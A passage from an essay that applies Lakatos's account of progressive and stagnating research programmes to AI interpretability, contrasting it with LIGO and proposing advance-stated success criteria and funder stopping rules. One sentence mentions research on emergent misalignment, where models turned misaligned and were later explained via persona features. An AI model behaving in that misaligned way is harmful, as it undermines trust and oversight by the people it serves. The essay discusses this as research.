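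Branahl also found one place where Lakatos himself used the word "stagnating", as a criticism of a programme whose theories lag behind the facts, so that it only explains chance discoveries or facts that a rival found first. Parts of practical interpretability fit this description well. Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment by questioning a model, and researchers later used the persona features to explain it. Lindsey's team now investigates incidents that have already happened. Such work can be extremely useful, but a team that did nothing else would be stagnating in Lakatos's sense unless its explanations also predicted something not yet seen.

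### How long to keep trying

LIGO's supporters had good reason to wait through eight years of data without a detection. They could use general relativity to estimate how strong gravitational waves should be, and so calculate how much quieter the detectors had to become. Geneticists could similarly estimate how many samples they needed. Researchers in the ambitious programme in interpretability have no such calculation. DeepMind's team could not determine how small an autoencoder's error had to be for its description to count as an explanation, so they could not judge from a better score how far they still had to go.

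Anyone who wants to continue could begin by supplying that missing number for at least one behaviour. They might state in advance how much of the behaviour a circuit must account for, on which unusual inputs it must still work, and whether it should also work in the next version of the model. A rival team that had only tested the model from outside would make its own predictions for the same inputs. A funder could agree beforehand to reduce its support if the rival team's predictions were better a set number of times.

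Lakatos's criterion does not set the number of defeats after which a team should stop, and that number can differ between teams. A company team that expects AGI within five years has reason to stop after very few, particularly if simpler methods are already helping. A university group with no such deadline can reasonably continue after more defeats, provided that it publishes them along with its successes.
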